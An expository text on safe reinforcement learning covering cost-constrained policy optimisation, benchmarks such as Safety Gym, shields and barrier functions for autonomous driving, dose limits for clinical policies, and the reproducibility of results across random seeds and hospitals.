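A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a limit to the standard model. The cost measures harm and is separate from the reward. A car might, for example, incur a cost of 1 for every time step it spends too close to another vehicle. Training then has to solve:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the policy's expected return, J_c is its expected total cost and d is the limit. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

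Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared setting a limit on harm with the usual practice of deducting harm from the reward. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle while requiring it to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn reward. A designer can't easily tell in advance which penalty will produce an acceptable level of harm, but can set that level directly with a limit.

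Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that a separate cost can carry over to new tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. Designers still have to define the cost, and any harm they leave out doesn't count towards the limit.

The Lagrangian method enforces the limit with a penalty that changes during training. It combines the return and the cost using a multiplier, λ:

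L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ [ J_c(π) − d ], with λ ≥ 0

The method looks for the policy that maximizes L when λ is chosen to minimize it. If a policy's cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy can't be the solution. If the cost is below the limit, the bracket is negative and L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those within the limit.

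In practice, the program alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ from the measured cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η [ J_c − d ])

If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 40 and the step size η is 0.05, the multiplier rises by 0.05 × (40 − 25) = 0.75. A multiplier of 1 would become 1.75, so each unit of cost would take 1.75 off the score that the policy is trained to maximise. If the cost then drops to 20, the multiplier falls by 0.25.

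The penalty weight λ grows only after the policy has done harm. If λ starts at 0 and the cost stays at 40, ten updates raise λ to 7.5, and the policy exceeds the cost limit during all ten. Achiam and colleagues saw one robot stay roughly within its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and its costs jumped. Starting λ at 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their return.

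### When an average hides the harm

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half. Its average cost is 25, so it meets an average-cost limit of 25 just as well as a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode. If each episode is one patient's treatment, a policy could harm the same kind of patient every time and still meet the limit. Discounting can also hide harm that occurs late in an episode, because it gives later costs less weight.

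Ray and colleagues list several stricter constraints. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some threshold. A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average cost of the worst share of episodes, such as the worst 10%. For the policy that alternates between 0 and 50, the worst 10% of episodes average 50, so a CVaR limit of 25 rules it out but allows the steady one. A constraint can also apply to each state separately, so that safe behaviour in one situation can't offset danger in another. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) presents a method designed to satisfy such constraints with high probability, though approximation errors can still cause an update to violate them.

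Stricter constraints take more data to check. In 1,000 episodes, the worst 1% is only ten episodes. If a fatal crash happens once in a million episodes, those ten will almost certainly not include one, and the worst 1% will look harmless. A worst-case constraint allows no episode to exceed the limit. No number of trials can confirm that, so checking it requires a model of everything that could happen.

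### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep a policy's cost within or close to its limit throughout training, not only at the end. Before each update, the algorithm uses data from the current policy to predict the return and cost of slightly different policies. It chooses the one with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is within the limit. If no small change would bring the cost back within the limit, it makes an update aimed only at reducing the cost.

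The changes have to be small because the predictions assume that the new policy will visit much the same states as the old one. For the idealised update, Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's cost is at most:

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest average difference allowed between the two policies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action.

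This bound can be very loose. For example, with γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. But if each time step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. A stricter version of the update guarantees that the cost stays within the limit, but it changes the policy too little at a time to be practical.

CPO did much better than its bound in the original tests, which involved running in a circle or collecting apples while avoiding bombs. It held the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot. In later tests on a wider set of tasks, the Lagrangian method stayed closer to the limit than CPO did.

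### Safety Gym and its successors

Those tests used OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a collection of simulated tasks for measuring safe exploration. A robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box in a cluttered space without entering hazardous areas, knocking over vases or touching moving objects. By default, each step with an unsafe interaction incurs a cost of 1. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the policy can't memorise a route.

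Ray and colleagues compared algorithms on the 18 tasks that contain hazards. They scaled the results so that proximal policy optimisation with no safety limit scores 1 on every measure:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The same with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
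| Trust region policy optimisation with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods almost met the limit but lost at least two-thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return but still had more than half of the excess cost. The last column matters most for safe exploration because it measures harm during learning. Even the safest learner did about a quarter as much harm per step as one with no limit.

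*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes Safety Gymnasium, released in 2023, as the modern successor to Safety Gym. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), its costs include entering hazards, displacing objects and exceeding speed limits. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25, so a robot can act unsafely 2.5% of the time and still comply. Two of the older algorithms tested in that paper earned higher returns but never found a policy within the limit. The paper's new method adhered to the limit better but still broke it frequently.

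Standard scores on this benchmark also have the weakness of averages because its limits apply to expected cumulative cost, as *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. That paper's two methods use a signal at every step instead, and they substantially reduced violations while keeping rewards competitive on eight of the tasks. Among other benchmarks, the suite in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* also covers conventional control methods, and *CRAX* (2026) aims to make the comparisons faster.

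A robot that avoids vases is only indirect evidence about a car. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, trained five constrained algorithms on 5,000 recorded Waymo scenarios and tested them on another 1,000, with simulated traffic that reacted to the car. A collision or leaving the road each cost 2. They also tested an addition that predicts how many steps remain before the next violation and gives this prediction to the policy. In each cell, the first figure is without the predictor and the second is with it:

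| Algorithm | Average cost | Reached destination | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 / 1.52 | 88% / 82% | 16% / 21% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 / 1.54 | 81% / 90% | 20% / 14% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 / 1.22 | 67% / 92% | 36% / 12% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 / 1.60 | 82% / 83% | 22% / 21% |
| P3O | 1.96 / 1.25 | 89% / 93% | 12% / 9% |

Without the predictor, TRPO-PID had the lowest average cost but left the road most often, in over a third of scenarios. The predictor usually helped on the Waymo data, but on nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving, it more than doubled the average cost of two algorithms. Even the best result, leaving the road in 9% of scenarios, is far too dangerous for a real car, so developers also check individual actions.

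### A shield for the merging car

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced a formal way to build shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The designer writes a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of forbidding a particular action in three consecutive states. The designer also supplies a simplified model of what the surroundings can do. An algorithm then finds the states from which the rule can always be kept, whatever the surroundings do within that model, and builds a shield that replaces any action leading out of those states.

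The shield doesn't depend on how the neural network works, so engineers can enforce the rule without understanding the network. In the original experiments, shielded programs performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a policy trained with such a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained under hard safety constraints. But a policy that was shielded throughout training may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield blocks, so engineers can't assume the shield is safe to remove afterward.

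For the merging car, the rule could be that everyone must be able to stop in time if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* uses a version of this calculation, with special cases for different braking rates. When both cars brake equally hard and the one behind starts no slower or reacts late enough, the gap needed between them is:

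(rear car's speed × its reaction time) + rear car's braking distance − front car's braking distance

A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate. Suppose the merging car travels at 6 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Cars in the target lane travel at 5 metres per second and brake equally hard, but their drivers take 1 second to react.

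- The gap to the car ahead must be at least 1.2 + 3.0 − 2.1 = 2.1 metres.
- The gap to the car behind must be at least 5.0 + 2.1 − 3.0 = 4.1 metres.

Counting the 5-metre car itself, the merge needs a space of about 11.2 metres. If the policy selects a 9-metre space, the shield replaces the merge with another action, perhaps slowing down.

Gaps are much smaller in the dense traffic that Bouton and colleagues studied, so this shield would make the car wait until someone left it an unusually large space. A shield could let the car edge forward only by assuming that another driver will yield, and its guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

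The braking assumptions matter just as much. Suppose the shield works as designed, and the car merges with exactly 4.1 metres behind it and then has to stop. If the driver behind brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead of 6, the cars collide at about 3.5 metres per second. If that driver is looking at a phone and takes two seconds to react, they collide at the full 5 metres per second.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* combines its distance rule with up to 11 Q-networks. If the main network selects an action that is not in a table of permitted actions, a network trained without that action selects another, and this repeats until the selected action is permitted. In ten runs of 100 simulated merges each, the system had no collisions and completed 89.8% of the merges. By the 3/n rule, the collision rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A Lagrangian method avoided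 collisions in 57.1% of merges. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoided them in 97.3% but completed 59.3% of merges.

Collisions returned when other simulated drivers forced their way into the car's lane. The system crashed in 4.6% of merging tests and 13.4% of multi-lane tests. Its average speed in the multi-lane tests fell from 7.34 to 6.69 metres per second. The system also received exact positions from the simulator.

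Two details of the rule are worrying. The study uses the same symbol for human reaction time and for its simulation step of 0.125 seconds. If the two are equal in the code, the rule allows for a reaction time several times shorter than a person's. The table of permitted actions must also include at least one action when the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and changing lane is unsafe. In that case it lists keeping the current speed as safe, although the gaps are already shorter than the guarantee requires.

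### Barrier functions and reachable states

A control barrier function suits continuous actions such as steering and acceleration. The designer defines a function h that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to another vehicle minus a minimum distance. At each step, the controller has to satisfy:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) h(current state), with κ between 0 and 1

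With κ = 0.2, a margin of 10 metres may shrink to 8 metres, then 6.4, then 5.1, but never below zero. If the policy's action would shrink the margin too quickly, the controller makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. The guarantee holds only if the prediction of the next state is accurate and the brakes are strong enough to make the correction.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, used barrier functions at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. Their policy maximises the average of the worst quarter of predicted returns, a form of CVaR, and the barrier function then corrects its actions. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision or other serious violation, along with the average speed in metres per second:

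| Method | Violations, standard traffic | Speed | Violations, dense left turns | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actor–critic method | 21.1% | 8.5 | 35.3% | 8.7 |
| Safety layer using a linear approximation | 22.5% | 8.9 | 36.1% | 8.4 |
| Lagrangian | 12.4% | 7.6 | 23.1% | 8.1 |
| Switching to a recovery policy | 15.0% | 6.5 | 15.8% | 5.4 |
| CVaR and barrier function | 4.5% | 7.3 | 7.9% | 6.7 |

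Compared with the ordinary method, the combination cut violations by more than three-quarters and reduced speed by 14% in standard traffic and 23% in dense traffic. The linear safety layer had slightly more violations than the ordinary method, which the researchers attribute to the layer's inaccurate approximation. The method with a recovery policy often switched to it too readily, and the car failed to make enough progress in 42% of standard episodes.

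The barrier function assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity over its short prediction period, so its prediction can be wrong if a driver suddenly accelerates. Li, Yu and colleagues trained a network to correct such errors. They also loosened the barrier condition when the policy was relatively certain of its decision, which was most of the time. Loosening the condition helps the car move but weakens the formal guarantee, and it also happens when the policy is confident but wrong.

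Reachability analysis finds every state from which the car can't avoid an eventual crash, by working backwards from the crashes. An exact calculation is feasible only for small problems, because the number of states to check grows as fast as a Q-learning table does.

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, trained one network to estimate whether an existing driving policy will stay safe from the current state, and another to estimate whether a correction could bring the car back to a state the policy can handle. The system changes the policy's output only when these estimates indicate that the car is in danger but can still recover.

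They tested it on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, in 244 of which the original policy crashed or left the drivable area. The system repaired 117 of those and kept 1,451 of the other 1,464 safe. Retraining the whole policy by ordinary reinforcement learning repaired almost as many but kept only 871 of the safe scenarios safe. In total, the corrected policy was unsafe in 140 scenarios and the retrained one in 726, compared with 244 for the original. In ordinary driving, the correction changed the average scores for efficiency, comfort and compliance by less than half a point out of 100. In one scenario the car avoided a crash by speeding up, which a shield that can only brake could not have done.

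Guan and Li's proof assumes that each action has exactly one possible result and that any disturbance leaves the car in a recoverable state. It also applies only to the exact sets of safe and recoverable states, while the car uses the networks' estimates of them. The 127 scenarios the system failed to repair may have been beyond rescue by the time it intervened, or its networks may have misjudged them.

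A car can also hand control to an expert when it predicts danger. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way on 400 scenarios based on Waymo recordings, then tested it on another 100. The threshold for handing over falls when the situation is unfamiliar, and the policy learns from what the expert does. In normal traffic, collisions fell from 21.2% with an ordinary actor–critic method to 8.8% with this one. When other vehicles behaved dangerously, they fell from 43.8% to 13.2%. Average speed fell by only about 5% in both conditions. The expert was another trained policy, so the experiment doesn't show that a human could take over in time. The car also wouldn't hand over control if it failed to predict the danger.

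### Dose limits, permitted treatments and clinician approval

Hospitals already use simple shields. Many infusion pumps have soft limits, which warn a nurse about an unusual dose, and hard limits, which block it. A learned policy needs the same protection. The AI Clinician's highest fluid level, for example, has no upper bound, so someone would have to set a maximum before a pump could safely deliver it.

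A limit on each dose isn't enough, because a policy allowed to give up to 500 millilitres of fluid every four hours can still give 9 litres over 72 hours. Designers can also limit the running total and how fast the dose may change, since abruptly stopping a vasopressor can be as dangerous as giving too much. But a patient who is bleeding heavily may need more than these limits allow, so a clinician must be able to override them.

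A permitted-action set restricts the policy's choices by removing unsuitable treatments in advance. Some are ruled out on medical grounds, such as a drug the patient is allergic to. Batch-constrained learning rules out treatments that are rare in the records, but a common dose can still be wrong for a particular patient. Fatemi and colleagues' dead-end rule restricts treatments by their estimated risk of death, so it is only as reliable as those estimates.

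Clinician approval can catch problems that no written rule covers, such as a patient who looks much worse than the monitor readings indicate. It is practical for sepsis treatment, where the policy makes a recommendation every four hours, but not for an automated insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes, because nobody can review 288 decisions a day. Clinicians can instead approve limits on what the pump may do, and the pump can suspend insulin automatically when it predicts low glucose.

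### Why a body is harder to shield than a car

A shield has to predict what each action will do, so it has the same difficulty as a sepsis simulator. Even if it correctly predicts a patient's response to a vasopressor once, the patient may respond differently a few hours later.

Treatment also has no equivalent of a car's brakes. A shield can block further insulin, but only sugar or another treatment can counteract insulin already in the body. Suppose a patient's glucose is 7 mmol/L and 1.5 units of earlier insulin are still active. If each unit lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L, the level will fall to 4.0, just above the usual low-glucose threshold of 3.9, so the shield blocks any more insulin. But if the patient has just exercised and each unit lowers glucose by 3 mmol/L, the level will fall to 2.5 even with further doses blocked.

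A car can often stop if it has no better option, though stopping is dangerous on a motorway. In intensive care, a shield has no obvious default action, because withholding treatment may kill the patient. Harm is also harder to define in medicine than in driving, since a drug may damage one organ while saving the patient's life, whereas a collision is nearly always bad.

Designing for the worst case can make a medical shield too cautious to be useful, just as it can keep the merging car waiting. Suppose a patient has a glucose of 12 mmol/L, and a unit of insulin could lower it by anything from 1 to 5. To guarantee that glucose stays above 3.9, the shield can allow only about 1.6 units. If the patient is among the least sensitive, that dose leaves glucose at 10.4, which is still too high. Allowing a larger dose requires a better estimate of this patient's response, which the pump can get only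 by giving insulin and measuring the effect.

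## Repeating the training to see whether the result holds

A shield or a cost limit works on whatever policy the training produces, and a second training run may produce a different policy. Most machine learning programs, such as image classifiers, train on the same data whatever the random seed. But a policy that learns online collects its own data, so a small difference early in training changes the data it collects next.

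If random attempts to merge succeeded in 1% of practice drives, and the program almost stopped acting at random after 200 drives, about 13% of training runs would reach that point without a success. In those runs, the car would probably learn to sit still, as Bouton and colleagues' car did in dense traffic. The other runs would have at least one success to build on, even though the code, reward and traffic were the same in every run.

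In offline learning, every run uses the same records, so the policy can't affect its own training data, but the results still vary. Q-learning trains a network towards targets calculated partly from the network's own estimates, so early errors can persist. Several quite different policies may also fit the records about equally well.

The seed fixes the network's starting parameters, the exploratory actions and the order in which the program samples past experience. Even with the same seed, two runs can diverge, because a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order, which changes how they are rounded. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined such sources of randomness one at a time. Software settings can remove much of this variation, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that they can slow training and may not cover every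 operation. It also argues that researchers should let others trace what happened in an experiment, show how much its results vary and draw conclusions that do not depend on one seed, instead of aiming for identical runs.

### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, made the problem widely known. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with one algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed significantly in a standard statistical test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Anyone who saw the curves labelled as two different algorithms would have concluded that one was better. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues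 reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

The experiment shows that such a split can happen, but not how often. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will produce groups that look very different by chance. The p-value also comes from a test averaged over all of training, and successive points on a learning curve are not independent.

The same paper found large differences between programs meant to implement the same algorithm. With the same network size, trust region policy optimisation scored 1,939 on the running task using its inventors' original code, 834 using a second version and 205 using a third. Network size also affected the score. Proximal policy optimisation scored 2,201 with two layers of 64 nodes and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 nodes. A team that compares its new method with a poor implementation of an old one can therefore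 report a large improvement that comes mostly from differences in the code.

Reporting only the best runs also inflates results. If an algorithm's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten runs will average about 65. *Let's Play Again* (2019) describes this as a multiple-comparisons problem, because a researcher who tries enough seeds will find one that looks good by luck. Developers can reasonably keep the best of many policies, as the AI Clinician's designers did with their 500 candidates, but they need fresh data to estimate how good it is.

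### Comparing algorithms from a few runs

More runs would help, but they take a lot of computing time. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, note that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. Papers therefore typically use three to ten runs, and many report a single average or median without its uncertainty.

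Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small random sets of runs to see what a team with a normal budget might have reported. The median scores varied so much that the published order of two of the algorithms may have been wrong. Reliable medians took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. Even with 100 runs on each side, comparing an algorithm with itself could show a difference of 20%.

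Scoring rules also caused confusion because some teams reported the highest score a policy reached during training, while others reported its score at the end. An algorithm called CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it far exceeded CURL's published result.

They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The scores below are invented, and come from eight training runs of each of two algorithms on one driving task:

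| Algorithm | Scores from eight runs (invented) | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54, 55, 56, 57, 58, 59, 90, 91 | 65.0 | 57.5 |
| B | 20, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65, 66, 67 | 58.5 | 63.5 |

A's interquartile mean is (56 + 57 + 58 + 59) / 4 = 57.5. Two lucky runs put A ahead on the ordinary mean, although six of its eight runs scored lower than seven of B's.

A bootstrap interval indicates roughly how much these figures might change with new runs. For A, a computer draws eight scores at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and calculates their interquartile mean. One draw might be 54, 55, 55, 57, 58, 59, 59 and 90, which gives 57.25. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval runs from 55.5 to about 81.8 for A, and from 51.5 to 65.5 for B. These overlap heavily, and an interval for the difference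 between the two algorithms would include zero, so eight runs are not enough to say which is better.

With several tasks, the bootstrap resamples the runs separately within each task and then pools them. Agarwal and colleagues found that this gave good confidence intervals with as few as ten runs per task, while intervals from three runs were too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap as the default, although the bootstrap usually needs more data than a method that assumes a particular distribution of scores.

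The interquartile mean works well for comparing algorithms, but it can hide the failures that matter most in a hospital or on a road. One of B's eight training runs produced a very bad driver, and the recommended statistic excludes that run's score. B's interquartile mean would still be 63.5 if the run had scored 0 instead of 20. Safety studies should therefore also report the worst runs, or plot every score, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

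### Sepsis policies that change with the settings

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested how much a sepsis policy depends on choices its designers could reasonably have made differently. They used the MIMIC-III records of 7,956 patients and a double deep Q-network with the usual 25 dose pairs. The baseline had one-hour steps and a state that included the total doses already given. Its reward at each step was the improvement in the patient's predicted chance of surviving 30 days. An LSTM network summarised each patient's history.

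The researchers changed one feature at a time, trained each version from five starting points and usually kept the one with the highest estimated value. They then compared how often each policy recommended each dose pair across the test patients:

| Change from the baseline | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Leaving past treatment out of the state | Some vasopressor at every time point, and more high doses of both treatments |
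| Four-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluid alone 34% less often |
| Rewarding long-term outcomes | More high fluid doses; in one version, the highest fluid dose 40% of the time |
| A GRU, a similar type of network, instead of an LSTM | Fluids significantly more often |
| A different random seed | Little change in fluids, large changes in vasopressors |

Leaving out past treatment increased the recommended vasopressor doses 1.6 to 1.8 times and fluids 1.7 to 3.1 times. It is unclear from the paper whether these figures refer to dose size or to how often the policy recommended the doses. Either way, a policy that gives every patient vasopressors all the time would clearly harm patients.

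Lu and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Too much fluid can fill the lungs, and vasopressors can damage the heart and blood vessels. Doctors therefore hold back when a patient has already had a lot of treatment, and such patients also tend to do worse. If the state doesn't include past doses, withholding treatment appears to lead to worse outcomes, so the program learns to give more. All three earlier sepsis studies that used deep Q-networks left out treatment history.

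The other results are harder to explain. LSTMs and GRUs are so similar that medical knowledge gives no reason to prefer either, yet they led to different treatments, and other changes affected them differently. Moving to four-hour steps made the LSTM policy favour high vasopressor doses and the GRU policy favour high fluid doses. Without treatment history, the GRU policy recommended the highest dose of both most of the time.

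The most troubling result is that policies trained from different random seeds had similar estimated values but recommended different vasopressor doses, so the usual score could not be used to choose between them. The policies varied even more between seeds with long-term rewards, which are closer to what patients want.

Such variation between seeds would be only a nuisance in a game, because a developer could play 1,000 games with each policy and keep the best one. A hospital has to choose using uncertain estimates from old records, and the seed it chooses determines whether some patients receive a powerful drug.

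Lu and colleagues found signs that the policies were wrong, not just different from each other. Differences alone would be harmless if the treatments were equally good, and doctors also disagree about vasopressors. But for patients with mild organ failure, both the LSTM and GRU policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend a vasopressor. For the sickest patients, they rarely recommended the highest doses, which doctors commonly gave. A program might learn this pattern if its training treated the severity of the illness as an effect of the treatment.

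The study tested an ordinary Q-learning method without the offline safeguards that keep a policy close to the records. Conservative Q-learning might reduce the disagreement by ruling out poorly supported doses, but it would not necessarily eliminate it. Sun and Tang found that the effect of step length varied with the training method even when they restricted the policy to doses that clinicians were likely to give. The comparison may also understate the disagreement, because two policies can recommend vasopressors equally often overall while giving them to different patients.

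Lu and colleagues suggest that developers could train policies under many reasonable settings, keep only the recommendations on which most of the policies agree, and ask clinicians and epidemiologists to examine those. The system could then withhold its recommendation where the policies disagree. This filter is sensible, but it can't catch an error that all the policies share. For example, if they all learned from patients whose doctors had stopped treatment, they might all recommend the same harmful dose.

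### Moving a policy to another hospital

Even if retraining on one hospital's records gives similar results each time, the policy may still fail at another hospital, where doctors' habits, patients' illnesses and the timing of measurements differ. Researchers test this by applying the finished policy to records from elsewhere or by repeating the whole training process there, but only the first method shows whether the policy itself transfers.

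*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* shows why a simple transfer may be impossible. Its researchers developed their method on MIMIC-IV and then tested it on data from 4,404 patients at an Amsterdam hospital. The Dutch database lacked several inputs, including two measures of blood clotting and a score for patients' other illnesses. The researchers therefore trained a second reward model using only the variables in both databases, applied it unchanged to the Amsterdam data and retrained the treatment policies there. Their test supports the method and the reward model, but it provides little evidence of how the American policy would perform at the Amsterdam hospital.

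A study tested VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, on records from another country. Its developers built it using the records of 3,002 patients, then checked it on 283 more at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), patients whose care more closely resembled the system's recommendations had 5.0 more days without a ventilator in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. The true difference may be smaller at Mayo, or the Seoul figure may be high by chance because it comes from far fewer patients. Neither figure shows that following the recommendations helped, since no doctor was using the system. Patients who are easier to treat may be more likely to receive the care it recommends.

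Transfer to a new hospital is harder to check for a policy than for a prediction model. A prediction model has to be accurate for the patients the hospital already has, but a policy also changes what happens to those patients, which can put them in states that neither hospital's records contain. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that the distance between a policy and current practice therefore indicates how much of the policy remains untested. Zhang and colleagues' steroid policy, for example, departed much further from doctors' practice in the records from other American hospitals than in the Boston records, so the other hospitals' records provide less evidence about its effects there.

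The same paper recommends testing policies across different years, staffing levels and treatment protocols as well as different hospitals. A second database is a weak test if it resembles the first. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry*, for example, tested two sepsis models on MIMIC-IV without retraining them. In one audit, where lower sensitivity is better, the older design's sensitivity rose to 0.10 while the researchers' own model had 0.01, and runs with several seeds confirmed the gap. But MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital, so a policy could pass this test and still depend on that hospital's practices.

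Moving a policy from intensive care to an emergency department would be a bigger change. Patients there are earlier in their illness, and many laboratory results have not come back. A policy that takes 24 hours of measurements as input would have to use an hour's worth, or values that someone has filled in.

Hospitals can adapt a model with their own data. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared five approaches across American and Swiss intensive care databases, from using an existing model unchanged to training a new one locally. The best choice depended on how much local data was available. Those models predict sepsis and do not choose treatments. Retraining a treatment policy locally would also raise the problem that Lu and colleagues found again, because the hospital would have a new policy, trained with a new seed, to evaluate.

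### Comparing driving policies in CARLA

Driving researchers can run a policy in a simulator as often as they like, which should make results easier to compare, but they use many different metrics. Delavari and colleagues counted 95 across about 100 studies that used the CARLA simulator. More than 50 of the studies reported the average return, which means little outside a single paper because a policy that scores 500 under one reward may drive worse than one that scores 50 under another.

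More than 40 studies reported a success rate, but these rates are hard to compare because they depend on when a drive ends and what counts as failure. Depending on the study, a drive may end when the car strays two or three metres from its path, crosses a lane marking, exceeds a time limit or stands still for 30 to 60 seconds. A cautious car that takes 70 seconds to get through a busy junction could therefore succeed in one study and fail in another. Collision rates vary too, because researchers may count crashes per drive or over a whole test.

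The studies also used different roads. CARLA has ten official towns, but most of the studies used only a few, especially Town01 and Town02, which have simple layouts. Researchers usually wrote their own traffic scenarios. Custom scenarios are useful for studying a particular hazard, but they make it hard to tell whether a higher score reflects a better policy or an easier test.

Common benchmarks such as NoCrash and the CARLA Leaderboard address part of this problem by fixing the routes and the scoring. Only 11 of the studies that Delavari and colleagues list reported the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions. CARLA can also record and replay a drive, which helps engineers repeat a test.

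A standard test does not show whether retraining would produce an equally good driver. None of the 11 most common metrics in the review measures variation between training runs, and running more test drives with one trained policy doesn't measure it either. Suppose a team trains a policy three times, and the resulting cars complete 95%, 90% and 70% of their trips. If the team publishes only the first result, 10,000 test drives would be enough to estimate that car's success rate to within about half a percentage point, but readers would not learn that the same training also produced a car that completes only 70%.

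For a car about to go on the road, the test of the policy it will use matters most, and the team can discard the other two policies. The variation between training runs matters when someone else tries to use the method or when the company retrains its network for the next release.

Sisask and colleagues trained a driving policy through self-play, and it scored far below Gigaflow's. The gap is hard to interpret because they had changed the original design in several ways, and chance may also have contributed. Several runs of the original design would help to identify the cause. Ten Gigaflow runs would cost less than $80,000, which a car company could afford but many university groups could not.

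### Shared data, released code and checklists

Shared hospital data have made sepsis research unusually easy to repeat. Researchers anywhere can use the MIMIC database for free after completing a training course and signing an agreement to protect patients' privacy. Lu and colleagues could vary the designs of earlier studies because they had access to the same database.

But shared data and methods can also spread a mistake. Tang and colleagues found that most papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis over the past decade, including some of their own, had misaligned the timing of their data, so the program sometimes used later events to predict earlier ones. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports that the resulting policies would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of all patient states. In simulations, policies with the flaw did not change mortality, while corrected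 policies cut it by 8% to 10%.

Repeating the original studies would not have exposed this error, because researchers had usually misaligned the test data in the same way. Frost and colleagues likewise found that tests on records grouped into fixed intervals can hide the harm that the grouping causes. To find such faults, researchers have to prepare the data independently or test the policy where its true performance is known.

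*ICU-Sepsis* (2024) is a small simulated sepsis task, built from real records, on which researchers can run algorithms with as many seeds as they want without access to patient data. Its creators say that it is only for comparing algorithms and should not guide treatment. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard procedure for training and evaluating policies on hospital records. Lee, Tang and colleagues argue that, without such a procedure, earlier work often used methods that could produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations.

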